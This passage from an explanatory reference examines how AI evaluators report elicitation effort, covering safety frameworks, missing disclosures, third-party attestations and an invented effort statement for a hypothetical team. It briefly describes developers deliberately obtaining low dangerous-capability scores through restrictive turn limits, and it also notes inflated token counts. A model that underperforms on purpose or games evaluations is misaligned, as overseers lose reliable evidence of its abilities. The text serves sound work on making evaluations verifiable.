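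Some academic proposals come closer to covering effort. Staufer and colleagues proposed Audit Cards in 2025. As McCaslin and colleagues describe them, these cards record the circumstances of an evaluation, including whether anyone independent reviewed the work and any limits on resources such as computing infrastructure and data access. They could help a reader work out why a team did little elicitation. In a checklist, Paskov and colleagues also ask evaluators to specify their prompting techniques and compute budgets.

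### Why hours are missing from the standards

Another team needs the final prompt to repeat a test, but it doesn't need to know how long the prompt took to write. A standard that aims only at reproducibility can therefore leave out most development effort. Development hours matter more for judging whether the first team searched hard enough for a good prompt, and how much work others would need to reach the same score without it.

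Practical concerns also keep hours out of the database that Reuel and colleagues built, which includes only items likely to appear in published documents. Pilot runs and decisions made during testing belong in linked records such as preregistrations, which are plans that researchers file before a study. Reuel and colleagues worry that evaluators won't use a form that requires unpublished information, because earlier reporting tools failed for similar reasons. But few evaluators publish their hours, so the database has no minimum field for them, and their absence doesn't trigger a warning.

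McCaslin and colleagues wanted different readers to give the same report similar grades, and had five people score two real reports to check this. A requirement to state hours would be easy to grade, since a report either gives a number or doesn't. But the number would mean little unless the standard also defined which work counts toward it.

### What companies promise

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, policies on how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

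One developer scored 75% for its elicitation clause, far above any company's overall score. The clause lists specific techniques but doesn't specify how much of each the developer will do. The graders assessed only the companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework describes.

Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. A promise of appropriate elicitation is almost impossible to check. A promise to match what a realistic attacker could do is better, and Google DeepMind's paper recommends such a standard. To check it, however, a reader needs figures for both the attacker's resources and the developer's effort. For gpt-oss, OpenAI gave an example figure for the attacker's resources but didn't report one for its own effort.

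Companies have some reason to avoid specific numbers in their safety frameworks. Under a California law, SB-53, large developers must publish these frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises 2,000 engineer-hours and records 1,500 has clearly broken its promise, but if it had promised only "appropriate effort", a regulator would have to argue about what was appropriate.

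A numerical promise would also make it obvious when a company weakens its policy. The assessment found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell such changes from reasonable updates. Anyone who compared the two versions of a policy would see a cut from 2,000 hours to 1,000. The company would still have to explain the cut, because better tools might make elicitation just as good in half the time.

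A company can meet an hours target with useless work, or a token target by running the same weak prompt a thousand times. A promise to continue until, for example, five iterations in a row bring no improvement would be harder to game, though a team could still choose five unpromising changes.

### What public results leave out

Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule in their database and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the minimum details needed to repeat the test. The token limit was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, from 93.9%. For agent tests, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run were always missing.

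These percentages may exaggerate how often evaluators leave their settings undisclosed. The database takes its results from evaluation software, leaderboards and voluntary contributions, so it could miss a limit that a developer states only in a PDF. In the AISI researchers' smaller survey of announcements, papers and leaderboards, 69% gave no token limit, compared with 95.6% in the database.

Even when the database includes a token limit, it may apply only to a single reply, which is what the field's name, "max_tokens", refers to in most software. An agent may write hundreds of replies, so this limit is a poor guide to its total. A separate field records limits on the whole run, but it was missing from every agent test.

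Outside evaluators disclosed somewhat more than developers. The database has results from both for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. For these, outside evaluators filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and developers filled in none.

Readers can also rarely compare results from different parties, since 98.2% of the model and benchmark combinations have results from only one. In 94 of 181 groups with results from more than one organisation, the results differed by more than the database's threshold of 5%. Differences in elicitation could explain many of these gaps, but so could chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. If a model's true success rate is 50% and two teams each test it on 100 independently chosen questions, their scores will differ by more than 5 points roughly half the time.

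Reports on particular models or benchmarks usually give more detail than leaderboards do. The next table lists what some of the evaluations discussed earlier disclose about effort. These evaluations aren't a representative sample.

| Evaluation | Effort stated | Missing or not counted |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Two weeks of evaluation, with dates | Headcount and hours |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Access and information that OpenAI provided | METR's own days and hours |
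| AISI's study of inference compute | Scaffold, token limits, attempts, submissions and reasoning settings | Tokens used by the model that graded answers |
| OpenAI on the worst-case risks of gpt-oss | Number of training challenges and the type of training | Attempts per challenge, compute and staff hours |
| Epoch AI on the Erdős problems | Dollar and time limits, attempts, and the cost of failed attempts | Work of building the agent |
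| Imperturbable's entry in Palisade's competition | 17 hours, and the scaffolds it started from | Earlier work on those scaffolds |

AISI and Epoch AI give the most detail on running effort, which software records automatically. In the table, only Imperturbable's developer gives a total for human work, and that was for a small competition entry, where one person could easily remember the hours. Even in that competition, only two of the five outside teams stated their development hours.

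The table also shows that a single yes-or-no question about disclosure isn't enough. METR gave dates for its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, so readers can see how little time METR had after the bug notice. Saying only that the evaluation took two weeks would have hidden this. For gpt-oss, readers get a precise number of training challenges but almost no information about the amount of training.

### Reasons for withholding details

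Evaluators have good reasons to keep some of their work private. A full account of how a team got past a model's safeguards would show attackers how to do the same. ISED recommends withholding such methods from the public, along with dangerous test questions and much of the test set, which developers might otherwise use to train later models. McCaslin and colleagues also don't require companies to reveal proprietary methods.

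These reasons apply mostly to methods and data, and much less to amounts. If a developer fine-tunes a model on 500 transcripts of laboratory work, publishing the transcripts could be dangerous, but disclosing how many there were, or how many hours experts spent writing them, would help an attacker very little. A rival company might learn something from these amounts about the developer's staffing or computing budget, but ranges such as "1,000 to 3,000 hours" would reveal less and still be useful to readers.

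There are exceptions. If a report states that two people got past a model's safeguards in 12 hours, attackers learn that the attempt is worth making, even if the report describes no technique. McCaslin and colleagues call this type of risk an attention hazard. Giving a range wouldn't help much, because attackers would learn the same thing from "under 20 hours".

ISED suggests giving the public enough detail to understand the result and giving trusted bodies, such as governments, more of the sensitive information. Developers might need the full findings to fix their models. In the example above, the public report could describe the test in general terms while a government institute received the 12-hour figure. The public would then have to rely on the institute to respond to that figure.

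The extra work involved is a weaker reason for leaving out effort figures. McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid adding much work for safety teams and found that a few sentences are enough for many of their criteria. Token counts are already in the logs, and recording hours takes little extra work. If six researchers each spend five minutes a day recording their time over 40 working days, they spend 20 hours in total, or about 1% of the 1,920 hours they work.

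Reporting effort is harder if nobody kept records, because reconstructing eight weeks of work from memory would take longer and give a less reliable figure. A small outside evaluator with three days to test a model may have better uses for its time than keeping detailed timesheets. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

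### Asking someone else to confirm the effort

When a developer can't publish a detail, STREAM (McCaslin et al.) lets it show the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute. The developer gets the same credit as for publishing if its report says exactly what it shared and the independent party provides a statement about it, called an attestation. STREAM specifically recommends this when only sensitive details could show that the elicitation was rigorous.

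An attestation of elicitation effort could be quite simple. The developer would give the institute its time records and logs, and the institute would confirm, for example, that the team spent about 2,000 hours, used 600 million tokens in development and ran the held-out set once. This would reveal no techniques, and it would be more useful than a statement that the elicitation was "adequate", because readers could apply their own standard of adequacy.

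Some of these figures are easier to confirm than others. An institute can add up tokens from complete logs in minutes, but it can't easily tell whether a timesheet is accurate or whether the developer left out the logs of an unfavorable run. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning about companies that control the evidence for their own safety claims. A similar problem would arise if an institute saw only the records a developer selected.

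Confirming quality takes more work, because an institute would have to read transcripts, look for failures the team could have fixed, and perhaps try some fixes itself. AISI had three working days for its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which would leave little time for such a review. The reviewer may also depend on the developer for money or access to its next model. ISED asks evaluators to disclose these relationships, and readers would need the same information about anyone who signs an attestation.

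METR's proposal to have another team try to improve the score would test the quality of elicitation more directly than a review of documents. If a developer declared for ten models that no easy improvement was available, and outside teams later found large gains with little effort on four of them, readers would have good reason to doubt its eleventh declaration. For dangerous abilities, the outside teams may need a version of the model without safeguards, because a failure to improve the public version's score might just mean that the safeguards worked.

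## How could effort figures from different teams be made comparable?

The two teams from the first section tested the same model on the same 100 tasks. Team A reported 38% and Team B 51%. Suppose the tasks are hacking exercises and both teams now publish their effort. Team A spent 400 engineer-hours on 12 iterations and gave the model one attempt of 2 million tokens at each task. Team B spent 60 hours, mostly supervising an AI agent that ran 150 iterations, and gave the model five attempts of 20 million tokens each at each task. Team B counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. In both tests, the model kept working until its tokens ran out.

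The answer to which team made the greater effort depends on the unit.

| Unit | Team A | Team B | Greater effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer-hours | 400 | 60 | A, by a factor of 6.7 |
| Iterations | 12 | 150 | B, by a factor of 12.5 |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 5 | B, by a factor of 5 |
| Tokens in the final test | 200 million | 10 billion | B, by a factor of 50 |
| Cost at $2 per million tokens | $40,400 | $26,000 | A, by a factor of 1.6 |
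| Cost at $8 per million tokens | $41,600 | $86,000 | B, by a factor of 2.1 |

Both cost rows use a wage of $100 an hour and count only the tokens in the final test. At that wage, the two teams' costs are equal when tokens cost about $3.47 per million, so a change in token prices can easily reverse which team costs more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports, for example, that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. A change in wages can also reverse the order. At $50 an hour and $2 per million tokens, Team A costs $20,400 and Team B $23,000.

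These totals still leave out the tokens used in development. Suppose both teams tuned on 20 separate tasks with 1 million tokens per task. Team A's 12 iterations used 240 million tokens. Team B's 150 iterations used 3 billion, and its tuning agent used another 3 billion to read the transcripts and write the changes. At $100 an hour and $2 per million tokens, the totals are now $40,880 for Team A and $38,000 for Team B, which narrows the gap from $14,400 to $2,880.

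### Listing the quantities

The easiest remedy is to publish the list of quantities without a total. This takes almost no work if the team kept records, and it doesn't depend on any one unit. But readers can use the lists to rank two teams only if one team is at least as high on every line. A third team with 60 hours, 12 iterations and one attempt of 2 million tokens clearly put in less than either A or B. Readers can't rank A against B without an agreed exchange rate between hours and tokens.

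Few developers publish a detailed list of elicitation conditions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found such lists underdeveloped in all three.

### Matching the budgets

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a large shared range. The same method works for two teams testing one model. Team B's results can be rescored at smaller budgets without new runs, because its logs record when each attempt first reached the right answer. Suppose the average score is 37% for one attempt of 20 million tokens, and 33% if that attempt has to succeed within its first 2 million. Most of Team B's lead would then come from its four extra attempts. Team A would have to buy 10 billion tokens, for $20,000, to test its set-up under Team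 B's limits.

In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a group of government AI safety institutes used the free method in a joint test of two unnamed models. Like other compute curves, the results rest on the assumption that a model would work the same way under a smaller limit.

Models with the same token budget may use it very differently. On Cybench, the harder of two hacking benchmarks in the joint test, one model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, while the other usually stopped long before the limit. Doubling the first model's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly helped, and the testers concluded that both models had reached diminishing returns before 1 million. The joint test dates from July 2025, and the newer models in AISI's own hacking tests kept improving at far larger budgets.

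Teams can match only running effort, and when their models differ, they must choose whether to match tokens or dollars. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 offered one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and tokens on three of eight benchmarks, but between accuracy and dollars on only one. Readers often can't match published results because the reports omit necessary figures. Of the 61 announcements, papers and leaderboards that McFadyen and colleagues examined, 34 didn't state the number of independent attempts per task.

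### A shared scaffold

Teams could run the model in a fixed public scaffold and report how much their own set-up adds to that score.

| Set-up | One attempt, 2 million tokens | Five attempts, 20 million tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Reference scaffold | 30% | 46% |
| Team A | 38% | Not tested |
| Team B | 33% | 51% |

Team A's development work added 8 points at the smaller budget. Team B's added 3 points at that budget and 5 at the larger one. The reference scaffold gains 16 points from the larger budget alone, so Team B's high score comes more from running effort than from its 150 iterations. Team A would score 54% at the larger budget if its 8-point gain carried over, but it may not. The 5-point gap between the teams at the smaller budget could easily be due to chance, with only 100 tasks.

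The small reference run costs $400 in tokens and the large one $20,000. The logs of the large run can supply both scores, and one organisation can pay for that run and share the results with every team that tests the model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the cost of 242 agent runs on a shared public leaderboard at about $46,000, an average of $190 each. Setting up a benchmark could take a person-week, and the leaderboard's software reduced that to hours. A team that uses the software will therefore report fewer engineer-hours for the same result than a team that doesn't.

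Comparing a team's set-up with a reference set-up requires the same token and attempt limits for both, but nobody has to count hours. The weak point is the choice of reference. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a general-purpose scaffold did worse than a specialised one in 9 of 12 comparisons on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on another. Such a weak reference would make every team's gain look large. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's models in the other, so a single reference would favour one company's models.

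### A shared reference model

Two teams can also compare their procedures, without converting hours into tokens, by running METR's check on the same reference model. Suppose the best known score on the 100 tasks with a certain open-weight model is 40%, with one attempt of 2 million tokens. With the same limits, Team A gets 37% and Team B gets 31%. If repeated runs confirm the difference, Team A's set-up is better at bringing out what this model can do.

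Running a finished set-up on the reference model costs each team about $400 at the same token price, but a set-up tuned for one model may not suit another. Repeating the tuning on the reference model would be a fuller check. That would take Team A up to another 400 hours, or $40,000, while Team B could rerun its 150 iterations for $12,000 in tokens plus some supervision.

The reference model has to stay the same for years. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that some providers replace a model's parameters without notice and keep the old name. This is a good reason to use an open-weight model and store a copy. The best known score may also change if someone finds a better set-up or the solutions leak into public scaffolds.

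Governments have not yet published a calibration of this kind. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint testing exercises by the international network of institutes, from November 2024 to July 2025, and reports finding none since. The main statistical analysis of the hacking part of the third exercise estimated the effects of token limits, tools, prompts and temperature. It had no term for the team that did the elicitation, so it can't show how much two institutes' results would differ if each worked separately on the same model.

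### What the last unit of effort added

A team can also report how much its last bit of effort raised its score. This can be calculated exactly when effort is measured in attempts. Suppose Team B solved 6 of its 51 solved tasks in only one of the five attempts. If it had made only four of those attempts, chosen at random, it would have had a 1/5 chance of missing each of the 6. The fifth attempt therefore added 6/5 = 1.2 percentage points on average. Models often succeed in some attempts at a task and fail in others. In the institutes' joint test, one model did so on 45 of 79 tasks from the easier benchmark, InterCode-CTF, and the other did so on 39.

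For iterations, the last gain is harder to measure. Suppose Team A's last three iterations took 100 hours and raised its development score from 6 to 8 out of 20 tasks. This suggests that the team stopped too early, but a two-task gain could easily be luck. Team B found its best set-up at iteration 90 and made no progress in the last 60 iterations. Its tuning agent had probably run out of useful changes, though an engineer might still have thought of a different kind of change.

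A team that saved every development score can report these figures without extra work. But each figure uses its team's own unit of effort, so a reader can't compare a 10-point gain from Team A's last 100 hours with a 1.2-point gain from Team B's fifth attempt without deciding how many hours equal one attempt.

### Incentives to waste or inflate effort

All of these methods assume that teams are trying to get a good score. A developer that wants to release a model without expensive safeguards would benefit from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, especially if reported with a large effort figure. It could get both by spending 400 hours on prompt wording while keeping a turn limit that cuts off most runs. A company advertising a coding agent instead wants a high score that seems to have taken little work, so it may leave out the set-ups that failed.

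*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, from the monitoring site AI Lab Watch, argues that developers do too little elicitation and so underestimate their models. It also says that companies share too little information for outsiders to tell how bad the problem is. AI Lab Watch is itself an outsider, so it can't measure the problem either. Developers could be doing too little elicitation because of haste or because they want low scores.

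Token counts are easy to inflate, even by accident. In the joint test, the institutes removed the tool that lets a model run Python directly, although Python was still on the machine. On InterCode-CTF, this increased token use by 604 million for one model and 372 million for the other, which Seah and colleagues give as 13 and 120 times. Success rates fell slightly, so effort measured in tokens would appear much higher with the worse set-up. A high reasoning setting is not reliable evidence of good elicitation either. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

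Requiring more disclosure doesn't fully solve this, because a paper with poor prompts can still pass an audit like the one in *Frontier Lag*.

METR's guidelines allow evaluators to exclude or rerun faulty runs, but if doing so lowers the score significantly, METR treats the drop as evidence that the low score is deliberate. A team can make any drop easy to check by reporting the score before and after its exclusions.

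### What logs and token records can verify

Complete logs let a reviewer confirm the prompts, the scaffold's actions, the number of attempts and the tokens per attempt. They can also reveal poor elicitation. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used language models to search its logs and found that technical obstacles, such as crashing browsers or missing files, had occurred in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. The search also showed that one scaffold's prompt contained examples from the test itself.

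Readers can't tell from a team's logs alone whether any runs are missing. If Team B ran its final test three times and kept only the best run, the remaining logs would look normal. The provider's bill is a separate check. Team B's logs add up to 16 billion tokens, so if the bill were for 36 billion, the extra 20 billion would match two missing runs of the final test. This check works less well for a developer that runs its own model, because the developer also produces the usage records.

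Even an outside team may have to trust the provider's token count, since many providers charge for reasoning that users can't see. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a provider can inflate the count by reporting tokens that the model never produced or by padding the reasoning with useless text. The paper is about overcharging, but either method would also make an evaluation look more thorough.

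*CoIn* (2025) proposes that a trusted third party use digital fingerprints to check hidden tokens, and also test whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer. In experiments, it detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) objects that cryptographic checks give little assurance when the provider controls the whole process, because the provider can fingerprint false data. It instead estimates the number of hidden tokens from the question and the answer. Such an estimate could expose a large exaggeration but can't confirm an exact total, because the amount of reasoning varies too much between questions.

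Special hardware could provide stronger evidence about the final run. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running a test in an isolated part of a processor, which issues a signed record of the model, code and data. The record could prove that Team B's 51% came from the stated model and scaffold, but not that the team had made no other runs or had looked hard for a better scaffold.

Human hours are the hardest to verify. Dated changes to the code can show that a claim of 60 hours over two weeks is plausible, but not that somebody spent all those hours on elicitation. *Safety case template for frontier AI* accepts audits of a company's internal quality management as indirect evidence of adequate elicitation, but warns that such evidence has limits. An auditor might confirm that staff recorded their time as they worked, but that wouldn't show they used it well.

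### An effort statement for Team B

A one-page statement can combine the list of quantities with the results of the comparisons that take fewer resources. It should also describe the people involved. *Audit Cards*, a 2025 proposal by Staufer and colleagues, found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and their access to the model.

The statement below is this reference's illustration, not an adopted standard, and all of its details are invented.

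| Item | Team B's statement |
|---|---|
| Result | 51 of 100 hacking tasks solved; 95% confidence interval 41% to 61%, which doesn't cover differences in elicitation |
| Model and access | Exact model version and test dates in the log; ordinary customer access; safeguards on; no refusals |
| People | One agent engineer, 45 hours; one security specialist, 15 hours; both had tested two earlier models from this developer |
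| Hours counted | Active work on prompts, the scaffold, supervision and reading transcripts; waiting and scoring excluded |
| Iterations | 150, run by an AI agent; best set-up found at iteration 90 |
| Development tasks | 20, none of them in the final test |
| Development tokens | 6 billion: 3 billion for test runs and 3 billion for the tuning agent |
| Fine-tuning | None |
| Inherited effort | A public scaffold and a public tuning agent, with versions in the log; hours spent building them unknown |
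| Running effort | Five attempts per task at 20 million tokens each; all 10 billion tokens used |
| Scoring | Solved if any attempt finds the secret string; the model isn't told whether an answer is correct |
| Use of the final test | Run once; no runs excluded or repeated |
| Scores at smaller budgets | Four attempts, 50%; one attempt, 37%; one attempt stopped at 2 million tokens, 33% |
| Reference scaffold | 46% at the same budget; 30% with one attempt of 2 million tokens |
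| Reference model | 31% with one attempt of 2 million tokens, against a best known score of 40%; tuning not repeated |
| Cost | $38,000: 60 hours at $100 and 16 billion tokens at $2 per million; reference runs excluded |
| Remaining failures | On 9 of the 49 unsolved tasks, the model lost track of earlier findings; two attempted fixes didn't help |
| Verification | An outside reviewer matched the logs to the provider's bill; nobody verified the hours |
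| Conflicts of interest | None known; the team paid for its own tokens |
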